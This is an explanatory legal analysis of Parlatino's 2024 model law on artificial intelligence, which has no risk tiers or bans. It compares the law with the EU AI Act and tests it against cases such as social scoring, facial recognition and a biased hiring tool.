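# Risk classification and prohibited uses in Parlatino's model law on artificial intelligence

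## What is Parlatino's model law, and does it sort AI by risk?

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, or Parlatino, is a regional body of national legislators based in Panama. Much of its work consists of model laws, which national legislatures may copy or adapt. In 2024 it published one on artificial intelligence, the *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe*. The published text does not sort AI by risk. Its thirteen articles contain general rights, duties that apply to AI of every kind, and a reference to a long essay on ethics that the drafters made part of the law. They contain no risk tiers, no definition of a "high-risk" system and no list of banned uses.

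A tiered law sorts AI systems, or uses of them, into legal classes by the harm they could do, and each class has its own rules. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which Argentina's Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2025) calls historic. The European Commission usually presents it as four levels. The top level, unacceptable risk, covers practices that the Act forbids, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or traits and treating them worse because of the score. High risk covers systems for purposes like hiring or credit, which companies may sell only if they meet special duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Limited risk covers systems such as chatbots, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal risk, and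 the Act adds almost no duties for it.

CELE (2025), a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, mapped AI rules around the world and found a settled trend towards laws built around risk. It also found that these frameworks mention human rights but often treat them as secondary. Parlatino's text has the opposite emphasis, with a long list of rights and no risk classes.

### Parlatino and the force of a model law

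Legislators founded Parlatino in Lima in December 1964. Its highest body is the Assembly, which sits above a board, a smaller executive and 13 permanent committees (Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay, 2024). National parliaments choose the delegates. The *Declaración sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) quotes the treaty passage that charges Parlatino with promoting economic and social development and strict respect for human rights. The declaration came out of a July 2024 conference and is separate from the model law. By then Parlatino had produced 112 laws, according to one member at its *Reunión de Directiva de Comisiones* (2024).

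None of these laws binds a country. Miguel Enrique Charbonet, the Cuban deputy who presented the AI text at each stage, said at Parlatino's *XLI (41ª) Reunión de la Comisión de Educación* (2024) that model laws are a reference for legislators and that each parliament has to adapt them to its own country.

Four of the model law's thirteen articles cover its purpose, its scope and how countries would put it into effect. Under Article 1, its purpose is to give countries "basic elements of judgement" for writing, updating or implementing laws on AI. Parlatino (2023) had used almost the same sentence in its model law on neurorights, the rights that protect the brain and mental privacy from technology. Under Article 3, if a country accepts the proposals, they should apply throughout its territory, in every public and private sector, and to all activities of the state and organised civil society.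 Article 11 leaves each country to make the administrative and legislative changes it needs. Under Article 13, an adopted law should take effect on publication, with detailed regulations soon after.

A country that liked the whole text would still have to pass its own statute, and its courts would apply that statute, with whatever risk classes or bans its legislators had included. The legislators would also have to rewrite Article 5 before enacting it. Articles 8 to 10 read like ordinary legislation, with phrases such as "the national State declares", but in Article 5 the drafters tell lawmakers what "the AI law" must include. They also recommend at one point that "the model law" treat neurorights as fundamental, although this text is itself the model law.

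### How Parlatino wrote and approved it

The project grew out of the neurorights law. While working on that law, the drafters concluded that brain–computer interfaces and AI were the two main threats to mental privacy and personal autonomy. On 29 June 2023, four committees met in Panama to hear talks, including one by Luis Del Vasto of Panama's government innovation agency on what AI is and why it needs rules. Another talk, on firearms law, also covered autonomous weapons.

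Three months later, Parlatino's committee on education, culture, science, technology and communication met in Montevideo at a world summit of parliamentary committees on the future, held from 25 to 27 September, and voted unanimously to write a model law. The summit's final declaration, which the drafters quote at length, called for legal frameworks on AI that start from international human rights standards.

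Parlatino credits the model law to a team of nine. Two came from UNESCO's science office in Montevideo, and another ran a UNESCO chair in Uruguay. The others were a quantum physicist, academics from Barcelona and Panama, legislators from Cuba and Uruguay, and Alfredo Jiménez Barros, Parlatino's technical coordinator.

Charbonet presented their work on 7 March 2024 to the committees on education, citizen security and health. Decisiones Panamá's *PARLATINO analiza borrador de ley modelo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a news report from the same day, called it a draft. A senator from Aruba asked for enough time to read it. Charbonet proposed sending out copies by the following week and taking comments until 30 April, and nobody objected, according to the minutes, Parlatino's *XL Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024). The law was due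 before Parlatino's executive on the afternoon of 7 March and its board the next day, but the minutes do not give the outcome.

The committee returned to the text on 4 July, this time with "approval" on the agenda. Under that item, Parlatino's minutes, *Reunión Extraordinaria de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024), record two decisions but no vote on the law as a whole. The committee agreed to add the rights of children and adolescents to Article 5, as Chilean deputy Sara Concha Smith had asked, and gave everyone until 1 September to send further suggestions. The next day, Charbonet told the other committees' leaders that Parlatino would keep working on the law in the second half of the year.

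The Assembly unanimously approved the model law on 5 December 2024, according to the minutes of Parlatino's *XXXVIII Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2024), which had delegations from 20 member parliaments. (The minutes give the year as 2025 in places, but this is an error, as the heading has 2024.) It is less clear whether the committee and the board had voted on the law first. Three days earlier, the committee had heard a list of the main model laws it had approved, which did not include the AI law but ended with "among others". The Assembly's minutes mention board approval only for that day's resolutions and declarations.

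The text on Parlatino's website may not be the one the Assembly approved. A note to item 7.16 cites the AI regulation as the European Parliament adopted it on 13 March 2024, so the posted text is later than the version Charbonet presented on 7 March. But it lacks the children's rights that the committee added to Article 5 in July. It therefore probably dates from between mid-March and early July, and could be the copy sent to members for comment. It also looks like a working document, since Article 4 still calls it a "Proyecto" (draft) and the numbering of Article 7 skips 7.6.

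Parlatino does not seem to have posted a later text, so anyone who needs the approved wording would have to ask for it. There is little reason to expect risk tiers in the approved text. The addition on children is the only specific change in the minutes, and no legislator who discussed the law at these meetings is on record as asking for risk classes, though it is unknown what people sent in writing by the two deadlines. The Parlamento del Mercosur (2026), the parliament of the South American trade bloc, has since cited the model law's list of ethical challenges in a recommendation, and the posted text has such a list.

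### The other nine articles

Article 2 makes the Concept Note, the long introductory essay on the nature and ethics of AI, an inseparable part of the law. It also gives those who apply the law wide latitude to account for new technology, as long as they respect the ideas in the Note. Article 4 states that the law aims for countries to commit gradually to rules on AI, with sustainable development as a goal and ethics as the basic criterion.

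Article 5 lists the rights, most of which the drafters took from a 2018 declaration by the University of Deusto in Bilbao. Article 6 leaves each country to name a competent authority, the national body that would apply the law. Article 7 gives that body sixteen tasks, ranging from bringing AI into school teaching to imposing penalties.

The remaining articles concern enforcement and remedies. Article 8 makes the rules compulsory for everyone in the country, whatever their location, schooling or income. Article 9 gives people a fast legal action against any public body or private party that unlawfully harms or threatens their rights, if no better remedy exists. Article 10 provides for full reparation for damage from AI that people did not consent to or were not properly informed about. Article 12 leaves the procedure for penalties to later regulations, which must guarantee a defence and an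 appeal to the courts.

Some of these provisions depend on how a system affects people. The right to human review in Article 5, for example, covers automated decisions that affect rights and freedoms, so it matters more for a program that screens loan applicants than for one that recommends films. But the model law never uses such effects to define a class of systems with its own duties, so a developer could not look up which set of rules applies to a product.

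### What counts as AI

The definition of AI is in the Concept Note and comes from a talk that the Chilean senator Guido Girardi gave at a seminar in December 2021. Parlatino had already used it for the neurorights law. Its first sentence sets a high bar, defining AI as a machine's ability to show the same capacities as human beings, such as reasoning, learning, creativity and planning. The second is much wider and covers systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some autonomy, towards specific goals. A country that wanted a workable statute would have to choose between them, because plenty of software that ranks job applicants fits the second sentence but falls well short of the first.

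The drafters then divide AI in several ways. Following the European Commission, they separate software (virtual assistants, image analysis, search engines, voice and face recognition) from AI embedded in machines, such as robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. They also mention a textbook scheme of four approaches: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Finally, they separate weak AI, which performs specific and limited tasks, from strong AI, which would equal or exceed human intelligence in general. In a footnote, they credit the wording of the passage on weak and strong AI to ChatGPT.

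None of these divisions sorts AI by how dangerous it is. Face recognition is in the same group as search engines, and weak AI includes voice recognition as well as medical diagnosis and self-driving. The drafters come closest to a scale of harm when they say that, for clear debate, arguments about simple expert systems that only advise should be kept separate from arguments about complex algorithms that automatically carry out decisions about individuals. A legislature could build a risk tier on that distinction, but the drafters did not.

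It would be a stretch to read risk tiers or prohibitions into the model law through its references. Article 2 requires respect for the Concept Note and its sources, which include the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. That proposal had a list of prohibited practices and a class of high-risk systems. But the drafters recommend it as further reading on ethics, alongside a UNESCO report on cultural diversity, and Article 2 protects the "philosophical and conceptual bases" of the Note. A court would need much firmer wording to treat a use of AI as banned.

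## Which uses of AI does it prohibit?

Parlatino's model law does not prohibit any use of AI by name. Item 7.3(d) tasks the competent authority with judging infractions of the rules on AI and imposing penalties, but no article defines an infraction.

Two rights in Article 5 come close to prohibiting a specific practice. The right to free expression online protects people from automatic filtering or blocking, denial-of-service attacks, the removal of search results "and other unlawful mechanisms". Read literally, this would make a social network's automated moderation unlawful whenever it limited what people could post, although the same clause requires speakers to respect other people's rights. The second right, not to be subject to decisions based entirely on automated processing, mainly requires that a person review them.

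Anyone who wanted to stop another kind of use would have to argue that the law forbids it by implication. They could rely either on the rights in Article 5 and the court action in Article 9, or on Article 2, which brings in the Concept Note and its sources.

### What the rights in Article 5 cover

The privacy clause gives people the right to control how others use their personal data and where it goes, so as to prevent any collection, sharing or processing that is unlawful or harms their dignity and rights. The clause on personal integrity protects fundamental rights "in cyberspace", above all privacy, honour and control of one's own image, particularly against harmful content. The clause on digital identity gives people control over their online identity, free from unwanted interference. Another clause requires providers of AI services to act against algorithmic bias. The first three clauses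 come from the Deusto declaration, which is about digital environments, and the integrity and identity clauses fit websites better than street cameras.

The model law only recommends neurorights and does not list them, so a legislature would have to take the specific rights from Parlatino's separate model law on neurorights.

Article 9 would let people enforce these rules in court. Its wording is almost identical to Article 43 of Argentina's constitution, which sets out the *amparo*, a fast court action to protect constitutional rights that many Latin American countries have in some form. A claimant can sue before the harm happens if it is imminent. But Article 9 omits the part of the Argentine article that lets an ombudsman or an association sue over harm to a whole group. This matters because many AI systems cause slight harm to a great many people, few of whom would go to court alone.

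### What Article 2 brings in

Article 2 calls for "all operators" to respect the Concept Note, its sources and even the references in those sources. The strongest basis for an implied ban is UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The drafters adopt UNESCO's approach, quoting it as a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies, then list its ten principles by name and refer the reader to the Recommendation for the explanations. In explaining the first principle, on proportionality and doing no harm, UNESCO's member states agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

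That wording is clear, but it makes a poor legal rule. The Recommendation does not bind states, and "should" expresses advice. It is also unclear who the "operators" are. The articles use the word only one other time, in item 7.8, where it refers to people who work in state institutions. If it has the same meaning in Article 2, that article puts no duty on companies. And if Article 2 turned every "should" in its sources into law, that would include any in the Note's other sources, among them a blog post from an online training firm, a trade-press list of eight big risks of AI, and popular science books from the 1970s and 1980s.

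Using the Recommendation only to help interpret the law is easier to defend. Article 5 lists it first among the texts behind the rights, so a judge deciding whether a system harmed someone's "dignity and rights" could consult it. The ban would then come from the privacy clause, and UNESCO's sentence would help the judge interpret that clause.

### The European Union's list

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally named eight practices:

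- manipulating people so that they make harmful decisions
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- recognising emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by bodily features to infer traits such as race or political opinions
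- live remote biometric identification by the police in public places

In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, García Majado calls several of these bans relative because the same system can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose or effects.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was the first yearly review of the European Union's list of prohibited uses, and most member states that took part in its consultation saw no need to change the list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) soon changed it anyway, adding bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A company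 may not sell a system whose purpose is to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only if they set out to make such material.

Parlatino's integrity clause fits the first of these additions quite well, since it protects people's honour and image from harmful content. A student whose classmate had made a fake nude picture of them could ask a court under Article 9 to order its removal. It is less clear how the student could get the app itself taken off the market. According to Parlatino's minutes of March 2024, Rodrigo Goñi, the Uruguayan deputy on the drafting team, argued for criminal penalties for false messages or images that damage the reputation of people, parties or institutions, but the articles contain no such penalty.

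### A municipal social score

Suppose a city combines unpaid fines, school attendance and neighbours' complaints into a score, and moves residents with low scores to the back of the queue for public housing. The privacy clause gives these residents a reasonable case, because the city used data against them that it had collected for other purposes. A judge could order the city to stop, at least for the person who sued.

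Article 2 is also strongest on social scoring. UNESCO's wording is direct, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, another of the Note's sources, included a ban on certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities.

The final EU Act extended that ban to private companies. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. The city in this example would probably break the first rule. A housing office that ranked tenants only by whether they had paid their rent might break neither. García Majado gives the similar example of an employer who rates workers on data from the job. UNESCO's sentence has no such conditions, so a country that took it literally would have a broader ban than the EU's and more disputes over what counts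 as social scoring.

### An app that covertly manipulates its users

A betting app could work out when each user is tired or upset and send its offers at those moments. The integrity clause does not mention people's freedom to make their own decisions. Neurorights seem closer, since the drafters regard AI as one of the main threats to personal autonomy. But they define these rights as protection for the brain and its activity, and a court would have to stretch that definition to cover an app that tracks taps and spending. The clause on consumer rights entitles people to truthful information about what they buy online, which would help if the app lied to them, but a well-timed offer can be truthful.

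The Note's sources add little. The 2021 proposal banned subliminal techniques, meaning stimuli that people cannot perceive, and only if they were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Users can see the betting offers, so that ban would not cover them. The Note also reproduces the Asilomar principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. Under the thirteenth, the use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably restrict people's liberty, "real or perceived". That could cover the app, but also a great many other things. In any case, people who do not know that an app is manipulating them will not sue.

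The final EU Act also covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that people can perceive, such as a chatbot that gets them to reveal their passwords. A regulator must show that the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by weakening their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An app that drove people into serious debt might meet this test, but one that sold them an extra pair of socks would not. In its review, the European Commission judged that existing bans already cover the most harmful "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure users) and promised to keep monitoring the rest.

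### Live facial recognition in a street

If the police connect street cameras to a watch list, the system processes the face of everyone who walks past, and none of them can control what happens to the data, which makes the privacy clause relevant. The police would answer that another law authorises the cameras, and a judge would then have to decide whether the scanning harms people's dignity and rights. Article 5 gives the judge little guidance because it doesn't list permitted purposes or require a warrant.

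UNESCO's position on mass surveillance supports protecting people in the street, but a city could argue that searching for twenty named fugitives is not mass surveillance, even though the cameras scan everyone. The Note's sources also conflict, because the 2021 proposal allowed police to use live recognition in some cases.

Courts can stop such systems even if no law bans them by name. In 2022 a judge in Buenos Aires ruled against the city's live facial recognition system because the city had run it without the oversight its own law required. A digital rights group had brought the case as a collective *amparo*, a type of action that Parlatino's Article 9 does not mention.

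The EU ban covers only the use, not the sale, of live biometric identification systems in public places for law enforcement. The police may still use them to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that allows this and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The European Parliament proposed a ban without exceptions, but it was not adopted.

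The EU ban does not cover shops, but other laws may still stop them from using facial recognition. García Majado describes how Spain's data protection agency penalised the supermarket chain Mercadona under EU data protection law for using facial recognition to keep out people with restraining orders against them. This is good evidence that a privacy rule can work as a ban, although the European rule specifically restricts the use of biometric data, which Parlatino's privacy clause does not mention. Parlatino's clause does cover both shops and police, so a bold court could use it to prohibit more than the EU ban does.

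The EU's bans do not keep such systems out of Latin America either. The European Parliament tried to stop companies from exporting banned systems, but other negotiators rejected the idea. European companies can therefore sell them abroad, as long as nobody uses the results in the EU.

### Could a country punish anyone?

The main objection to a ban through Article 2 is the principle of legality, under which a state may punish only conduct that the law already defined as an offence. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied this principle to administrative penalties in *Baena Ricardo and others v. Panama* (2001). Panama had dismissed 270 public employees over a demonstration and work stoppage in December 1990, using a law it passed several days after those events. The court found against Panama, reasoning that administrative penalties, like criminal ones, are an exercise of the state's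 power to punish, so people must be able to know the rule before they act.

A fine for social scoring under Article 2 would probably fail because, to discover the offence, a developer would have to read the explanation of a principle in a UNESCO document that the Concept Note cites. Article 12 contains procedural guarantees but does not define the offence. The competent authority might define it, since item 7.3(c) lets it issue general regulations on the "correct" use of AI, but in some countries only a statute can create an offence.

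In the EU, by contrast, a company can look up both the banned practices and the fines for them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the AI Act. It is still unclear how well this works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the original bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. The forum dates enforcement of the bans to August 2025, but the Commission's review gives August 2026, so the lack of announced action may mean little.

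Supporters of an implied ban reasonably reply that a court can stop a use of AI without punishing anyone. Even without an offence, a judge could order the city to switch off its social score under Article 9, and people could obtain repair for some of the damage under Article 10. But Article 9 covers only unlawful harm, so the judge would still need to find a rule that the city had broken, most likely the privacy clause. The order might also bind only that city, so another could do the same thing. Relying on court orders would protect people who sue but give developers little idea in advance of what they may build.

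### Autonomous weapons

The model law opens with background that includes a warning about weapons. At the June 2023 meeting, the Argentine deputy Ramiro Gutiérrez and the criminal law specialist Rodrigo Bentaberry called for urgent updates to the legal instruments on arms, to cover weapons that select, seek and hit a target with almost no human involvement. They said such weapons generally end up with organised crime. But this passage is not part of the law itself, because it comes before the Concept Note and Article 2 incorporates only the Note.

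The Note itself includes the eighteenth Asilomar principle, that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. A government could accept that principle and still buy such weapons. UNESCO's Recommendation goes further and states that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. As a ban, that provision has the same weaknesses as the line on social scoring.

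In March 2024, Arthur Vallejo, a senator from Aruba, noted that the European Parliament had taken a position on AI in weapons and asked how the model law dealt with the subject. Charbonet answered that the law covered the military use of AI, then spoke about a January 2014 declaration in which the region's heads of state had called the region a zone of peace. Parlatino's minutes do not record Charbonet citing any article. Gutiérrez added that Parlatino had recently approved an addendum on AI to its separate model law on firearms.

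No article in the posted version of the AI law mentions weapons, armed forces or defence. Charbonet was right in a weak sense, because Article 3 extends the law to all activities of the state and makes no exception for the military. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An army that used AI to choose recruits would have to respect the general rights in the law, but the articles contain no rule on whether a drone may choose its own target.

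Legislators returned to the subject at a conference that July. In the preamble to Parlatino's *Declaración*, they described autonomous weapons as a serious danger to peace and security, but none of the demands that follow is about weapons. The closest is a call for rules that make it possible to prevent, detect or suspend systems "whose dangers are considered unacceptable". The *Declaración* does not define an unacceptable danger or name anyone to judge it.

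## What duties does it place on AI that can seriously harm people?

The model law has no special duties for AI that can seriously harm people. Companies and public bodies have the same four duties for every system and sector: they must explain how algorithms contribute to decisions, let a person review automated decisions that affect rights, act against bias and repair harm. These duties do not become stricter as the possible harm grows. A hospital that used AI to choose which patients to treat first would have the same list of duties as a cinema that used it to recommend films, although fewer of them would apply to the cinema's system.

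The Concept Note comes closer to a sliding scale. The twenty-first Asilomar principle calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to a risk's expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks. The twenty-second calls for strict control of systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. But no article makes either principle a duty for anyone in particular.

Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), traces the EU AI Act's risk classes to the principle of proportionality. The European Commission reasoned that the legal definition of AI was so broad that burdening every system that met it would be excessive. The model law also defines AI broadly, but its duties are so general that they would place little burden on the maker of a harmless system. The more serious worry is that these duties are too light for a system that can deprive people of their livelihoods.

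A good test case from the Note is a hiring system that learns from past decisions and discriminates against women or ethnic minorities because employers used to pass them over. Suppose a software firm sells such a tool to a supermarket chain, which receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs.

### The duty to explain

Article 5 gives everyone the right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that algorithms support, and about how the processing of their data could affect them. An algorithm only has to support the decision for this right to apply, so a job applicant could ask for an explanation even if a recruiter had made the final choice.

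The model law does not specify who must answer, but it makes companies and public bodies responsible for decisions they make using algorithms, so the duty most naturally falls on the supermarket. The supermarket may not know the answer, though. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the EU law, warns that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring hard to detect. The software firm might also keep its scoring method secret, and nothing in the model law requires it to tell customers how the tool works.

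It is also unclear how much information is enough. The supermarket could truthfully reply that the tool considers experience, education and availability, but that would not help a rejected woman find out whether the tool marks women down.

### Human review as a threshold

The clause on human review covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect people's personal development and rights. Of the four duties, it comes closest to a rule for serious cases, because whether it applies depends on how the decision affects someone.

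If the tool rejected 900 applicants before anyone had read their CVs, the applicants would have a strong claim to a human review, because losing a job opportunity affects a person's development and, if discrimination was the cause, their right to equal treatment. The clause would also cover a program that by itself cut off welfare payments or refused loans.

The clause works much less well if the system only advises. Suppose the tool scores all 1,000 applicants and a recruiter interviews the 40 with the highest scores. The supermarket would argue that the recruiter made the decision, although the bias would do the same damage. A court might not accept this. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Courts in Latin America could read Parlatino's clause the same way, but they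 do not have to, and the word "exclusively" gives the supermarket a good argument.

The Note helps to explain the drafters' choice by quoting the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina, who sees an enormous difference between using intelligent systems to help make decisions and handing significant decisions over to them. The distinction is morally reasonable but a poor guide to harm, because people often follow a machine's advice. A doctor who trusts a program's wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient as badly as a program acting alone could.

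The clause also does little about harm that reviewing a decision can't prevent or correct. A review comes too late if a self-driving car has already hit a pedestrian, and there may be no decision to review if a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking medicine.

The clause also does not separate grave effects from slight ones. A small automatic parking fine probably qualifies because it affects a driver's property rights, while the doctor's diagnostic program probably does not. If a system qualifies, the only requirement is the review. The clause sets no deadline for it and does not specify what the reviewer must know or whether the applicant has to request it.

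### Bias and repair

Providers of AI services, public or private, must take "positive actions" to prevent, mitigate and repair bias in algorithms and automated decision processes. This duty has no threshold, so it applies whether the system decides or advises, and before it has harmed anyone. That makes it the most useful of the duties for the hiring tool.

The software firm clearly has this duty. It is less clear that the supermarket does, because a company that uses a tool to fill its own vacancies is not obviously providing an AI service to anyone. It is also hard to tell when a provider has done enough. The firm could delete the applicants' sex from its records and call that a positive action, but the tool might still give women lower scores for career breaks. The model law does not require the firm to test for this or keep any results.

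Article 5 of Parlatino's text gives people the right to full repair of damage from the use of AI, unless the damage came from their own carelessness or intent. They are also entitled to advance information about the risks, quick procedures for getting the damage repaired, and alternatives to court, such as mediation or arbitration, in which human beings decide. The article does not require the company to be at fault, so a court could make even a careful company pay.

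It is less clear which company that would be. The Note raises the question of whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner is responsible when a self-driving car causes an accident, but the articles do not answer it. The software firm and the supermarket could therefore each blame the other.

Article 10 is narrower, because it depends on a lack of consent or proper information. If an applicant had read a clear notice about the tool and clicked "I agree", the claim would still fit Article 5, but the supermarket would argue that Article 10 sets the limits of the right. Under either article, the applicant would probably have to show that they were denied the job because of bias. To do that, they would need to know how the tool had scored other people, and the model law does not require anyone to keep records of those scores.

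### What the authority could do

The competent authority's power to punish is weak, because the articles define no offences and set no fines. Even without the legality objection, an official who found that the hiring tool discriminated would not know what offence to charge, whom to charge, or how large a fine to impose. The articles also contain no express power to demand documents, test software or take a system off the market, so the official might not be able to find the discrimination in the first place.

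The authority's power to issue general regulations under item 7.3 is a more promising basis for special duties on risky systems. For example, the authority could require every maker of hiring software to test for bias and hand over the results. The model law neither requires nor rules out such duties for one kind of system, but the authority's power to impose them would depend on national law.

The EU Act gives regulators more enforcement powers. For example, if a high-risk system lacks technical documentation or isn't registered, they can order the maker to correct this, and restrict, ban or recall the system if the maker doesn't. Fines for breaking the main high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

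### A provision adapted from the EU AI Act

Item 7.16 requires the authorities in each country to write codes of conduct, and to encourage others to write them, on assessing and preventing the harm that AI can do to vulnerable people. The codes should also cover accessibility and gender equality. The drafters' reason is that AI systems can discriminate, perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination and create new ones. Their note says the item was adapted from the EU text of March 2024.

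Both the reasoning and the remedy appear in the European Parliament's *Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), but in different places. The reasoning matches, almost word for word, a sentence in recital 58, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. That sentence is about systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The sentence before it classifies these systems as high risk because they determine whether people can get loans or essential services such as housing and electricity. Parlatino's model law leaves out the phrase "used for these purposes", which turns a statement about credit scoring into one about AI in general.

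The remedy comes from Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. One paragraph encourages makers of AI that is not high risk to adopt the high-risk requirements. The next covers codes for all AI systems, and its item on vulnerable people has the same wording as Parlatino's.

The EU imposes binding duties because of this danger of discrimination, while item 7.16 responds only with codes. The drafters' choice is understandable, since a code for all AI systems suits a law without risk classes, and a small country can write one without setting up an inspection service. They also made the provision firmer in one respect, by requiring Parlatino's authorities to write codes themselves, whereas the EU and its member states only have to help others do so. But companies can normally ignore a code they have not signed, and the model law does not make this one compulsory, so the maker of the hiring tool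 could stay out. Recital 57, just before the one the drafters used, would have suited this tool better, since it classifies hiring systems as high risk because they can perpetuate historical discrimination throughout recruitment.

### The same tool under the EU's high-risk rules

AI can count as high-risk under EU law in two ways. The first is through product safety law, which covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product such as a medical device. In 2026 the EU narrowed "safety component" to AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes features that only add convenience or efficiency. The second is through the list of uses in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The hiring tool falls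 under employment, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.

The tool would be high risk even if a recruiter made every final decision. Some systems for the listed uses are exempt from the high-risk duties, for instance because they only index or translate files. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling. Gil Gasiola argues that the exempt systems have their own rules and therefore form a separate risk level, which the Commission's four-level pyramid omits. For example, their makers must document why the system qualifies for the exemption.

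The main duties for the hiring tool compare as follows:

| | Model law | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker: risks** | Inform people of risks in advance | Find and reduce risks, including foreseeable misuse, throughout the tool's life |
| **Maker: training data** | Act to prevent, mitigate and repair bias | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias |
| **Maker: records** | No duty | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs |
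| **Maker: human oversight** | No duty | Design the tool so that people can understand and oversee it |
| **Maker: before sale** | No duty | Assess conformity with the rules, add the CE mark and register the tool |
| **Employer: human role** | Provide human review of automated rejections | Assign competent people to oversee the tool |
| **Employer: records** | No duty | Keep the logs |
| **Employer: applicants** | Explain the logic of the decision | Tell applicants about the tool and, if its use harms them, explain its role on request |

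The EU duty on training data directly addresses the biased records. Before selling the tool, the software firm would have to check whether the data represented the people who would apply. It would also have to look for feedback loops, in which the tool's outputs become training data for later versions.

Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The EU lets makers of high-risk systems process this information to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to companies that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. The model law has no equivalent, so a firm that tried to fulfil its bias duty could breach a country's data protection law.

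The EU rules have weaknesses too. The maker of a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment, so a careless or dishonest firm could pass a bad product, though it would still have to keep documents and logs that a regulator could examine. The EU Act also has no general right to compensation, so victims must rely on other laws, such as those on defective products. Parlatino's right to full repair, as written, goes further.

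The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were originally due to apply to hiring tools on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponing that date entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

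The European Union explained the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards, which help companies show that they comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high risk were also late. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on drafts until 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Until December 2027, people in the EU rejected by a biased hiring tool will have to rely mainly on older laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment at work.

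## Why does it have no tiers, and what would a country have to add?

The drafters explained why the model law is broad, but not why it has no risk tiers. They wrote in Article 2 that the law should leave wide room for new developments because AI is advancing ever faster. Charbonet repeated this almost word for word when he presented the text in March 2024.

Víctor López Cabrera, the Panamanian academic on the drafting team, gave another reason at the same meeting. According to Parlatino's minutes, he called the model law a broad proposal that countries could fit to their own circumstances. He had just complained that computer specialists import AI models and apply them unchanged, even though the settings for diagnosing an 80-year-old differ between the interior of Panama and Switzerland.

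Neither reason rules out tiers, because a country could write its own list of high-risk uses and change it as the technology changed.

Any further explanation is inference. The drafters knew about tiered laws, since they drew on the EU's, but their other sources probably do more to explain the lack of tiers. They used UNESCO's principles and the Deusto declaration and, according to a footnote in Parlatino's text, drew on earlier model laws on science and neurorights for parts of Article 7. A law based on these sources would tend to consist of principles, rights and tasks for officials.

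At least one drafter wanted firmer rules. Later on the day of Charbonet's presentation, Rodrigo Goñi said it was important to set limits that nobody may cross, and linked them to human rights. A list of banned uses would be an obvious way to set such limits, though he did not ask for risk classes.

### What the region has done

The Mercosur Parliament took a similar approach to Parlatino's in a recommendation of 27 April 2026 to the trade bloc's Common Market Council. The recommendation, *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (Parlamento del MERCOSUR, 2026), cites the model law, and its clause letting each country choose a competent authority is almost identical to Parlatino's Article 6. The recommendation has no tiers or bans. It calls for continuous monitoring of AI's impact in proportion to the risks, but does not explain how to measure them or what should happen if they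 are serious. It is firmer on medicine, recommending that humans make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Parlatino's articles contain no such rule for any particular field.

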